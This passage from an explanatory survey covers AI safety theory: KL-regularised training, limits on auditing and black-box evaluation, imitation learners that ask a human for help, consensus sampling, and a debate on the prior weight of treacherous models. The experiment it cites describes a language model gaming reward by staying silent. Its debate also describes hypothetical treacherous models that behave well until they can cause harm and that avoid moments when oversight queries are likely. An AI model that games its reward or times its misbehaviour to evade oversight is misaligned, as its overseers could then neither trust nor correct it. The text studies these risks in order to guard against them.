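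The reference policy may also be less trustworthy than it looks. Language model developers usually use a model trained to imitate people, which in unfamiliar situations gives some probability to things people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can exploit this to get nearly the maximum reward with a small penalty. In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a limit on its divergence from the imitation model, it learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. Starting the silence used up much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it added little, since the imitation model gives high probability to continuing a pattern.

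They also show that limiting the total variation distance between action probabilities is worse. Even if the reference perfectly copies the trusted policy, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, and those are the dangerous ones if the reward is wrong.

### What the query bounds assume

In the corridors, every action earns the same reward, so training does not influence what the agent does there. Policies from real training may share much more structure, as the grid paths do. Shihab and colleagues also applied their formulas to agents trained in a simulated maze and a simple video game, but they inserted the unusual behaviour themselves.

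The results also depend on which policies the auditor considers. Shihab and colleagues note that their corridor environment has many optimal policies besides the 1,024 on the list. For example, an agent could take the unusual action in any combination of corridors, which gives 2^1,024 policies. An auditor can identify any of these by asking about each corridor once, and 1,024 queries is exactly the number needed if every query halves the set of remaining policies. The environment is therefore a worst case for the short list and a best case for the long one, although both require about the same number of queries.

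Another drawback of occupancy measures, for anyone interested in goals, is that they don't capture what a policy would do in states it never reaches. In the coin game, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end of the level can have the same occupancy measure. They then count as one in the capacity unless the auditor includes levels where the coin isn't at the end.

The bounds apply to an auditor who sees only the agent's actions. Under the same restriction, Srivastava (2026) finds in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that it takes about 1/ε random tests to encounter a behaviour that occurs in a fraction ε of test cases. For example, if one test drive in a thousand involves snow, a self-driving car needs about a thousand drives to encounter snow once. An evaluator who can inspect the network's internals can avoid this limit if they have a sample of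 the inputs the system will meet after release and a probe that can recognize the internal state that triggers the behaviour.

### Acting only as far as the candidates agree

An agent can sometimes act safely without knowing which policy on a list is the right one, just as Bellot's observer could sometimes rule out an action without knowing the agent's model of the world. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this idea to an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. When the candidate policies disagree, the agent declines to decide, like a selective classifier, but it can then ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

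The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each, and updates the probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It then goes down the list from the most probable model, keeping each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those above it. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 5%, the imitator keeps the first three.

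The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose the three models assign probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% to a driver braking, and the only other action is steering. The imitator brakes with probability 70%, steers with probability 10%, and asks the demonstrator in the remaining 20% of cases. If one model assigned 100% to braking and another assigned 100% to steering, the imitator would always ask.

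The guarantee requires the true model to be on the list. If its prior probability is w, the probability that the imitator keeps it at every step is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% when w = 1% and α = 0.01%. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never chooses one that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator does, although the bound on their probability falls only slowly as the events become rarer. Unlike most results on imitation, these hold in a world that never resets after a mistake.

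An imitator that always asked would be equally safe, so the bound on requests matters as much as the guarantee. If there are A possible actions, the cubes of the request probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Since the total is finite, requests must become rarer, though they may never stop. The bound is too large to be useful in practice. With two actions and the values of w and α above, it is about 5 × 10^15.

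The imitator did far better in a toy example, where it had to learn three clients' tastes in restaurants from about half a million possible models. It asked 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, and no client left because of bad recommendations in any of 20 runs. Most steps required no recommendation, so it asked about 4% of the times it had to make one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that, in general, an agent must either ask a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are reversible, both the rate of asking and the extra risk approach zero. In a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts by itself in states similar to those it has already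 asked about, and asks for help in all others.

Agreement between models can also replace the demonstrator. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several generative models without knowing which are safe. Its algorithm draws an output from a random model and tends to accept it only if enough of the other models could also have produced it. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where s is chosen in advance. If three of five models each have a one-in-a-million risk, then with s = 3 and R = 10 the risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other two do. The method requires the safe models to often give similar probabilities to the same outputs, but even harmless language models may overlap very little.

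### When the right model has little prior weight

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the main objection to the imitator in the comments on Cohen's post presenting the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Suppose there are N equally probable models, only one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On all but one of the decisions, a single bad model disagrees with the rest, which are right. On the remaining decision, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, because in both of them one model disagrees with all the others. It therefore has to query every time, and most of the answers eliminate only one model, just as each query in the corridors exposes only one policy.

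The number of requests the imitator makes grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the correct model. With halving, it would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano thought it would not be surprising if the correct model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, which behaves well until it sees a chance to do harm. The correct model's prior weight could then be smaller than the treacherous model's by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, and the imitator would need far too many requests.

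Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic because, early in training, large groups of models make different predictions, so each answer removes many at once. Cohen also expected treacherous models to favour the same few moments, when they could do the most harm, so a single request at such a moment would expose them all. Christiano replied that capable models would avoid moments when the imitator is likely to make a request, because those are bad times for treachery.

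Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a way to reduce the number of requests. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and we know the bad models have a combined prior weight of at most ε. If the weight behind one of two actions exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, the bad models can't account for the whole difference, so the imitator can take that action without asking. It asks only when the difference is ε or less. At first each answer removes about half the remaining weight, and later at least one model. If the correct model has a weight of at least δ, the total number of requests is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 17.

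Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for such a demonstrator if ε/δ is small, but thought the ratio could well be 2^100 or more. Cohen expected it to be small. A treacherous model has to work out both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it, so he argued that the part that works out the right answer should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it.
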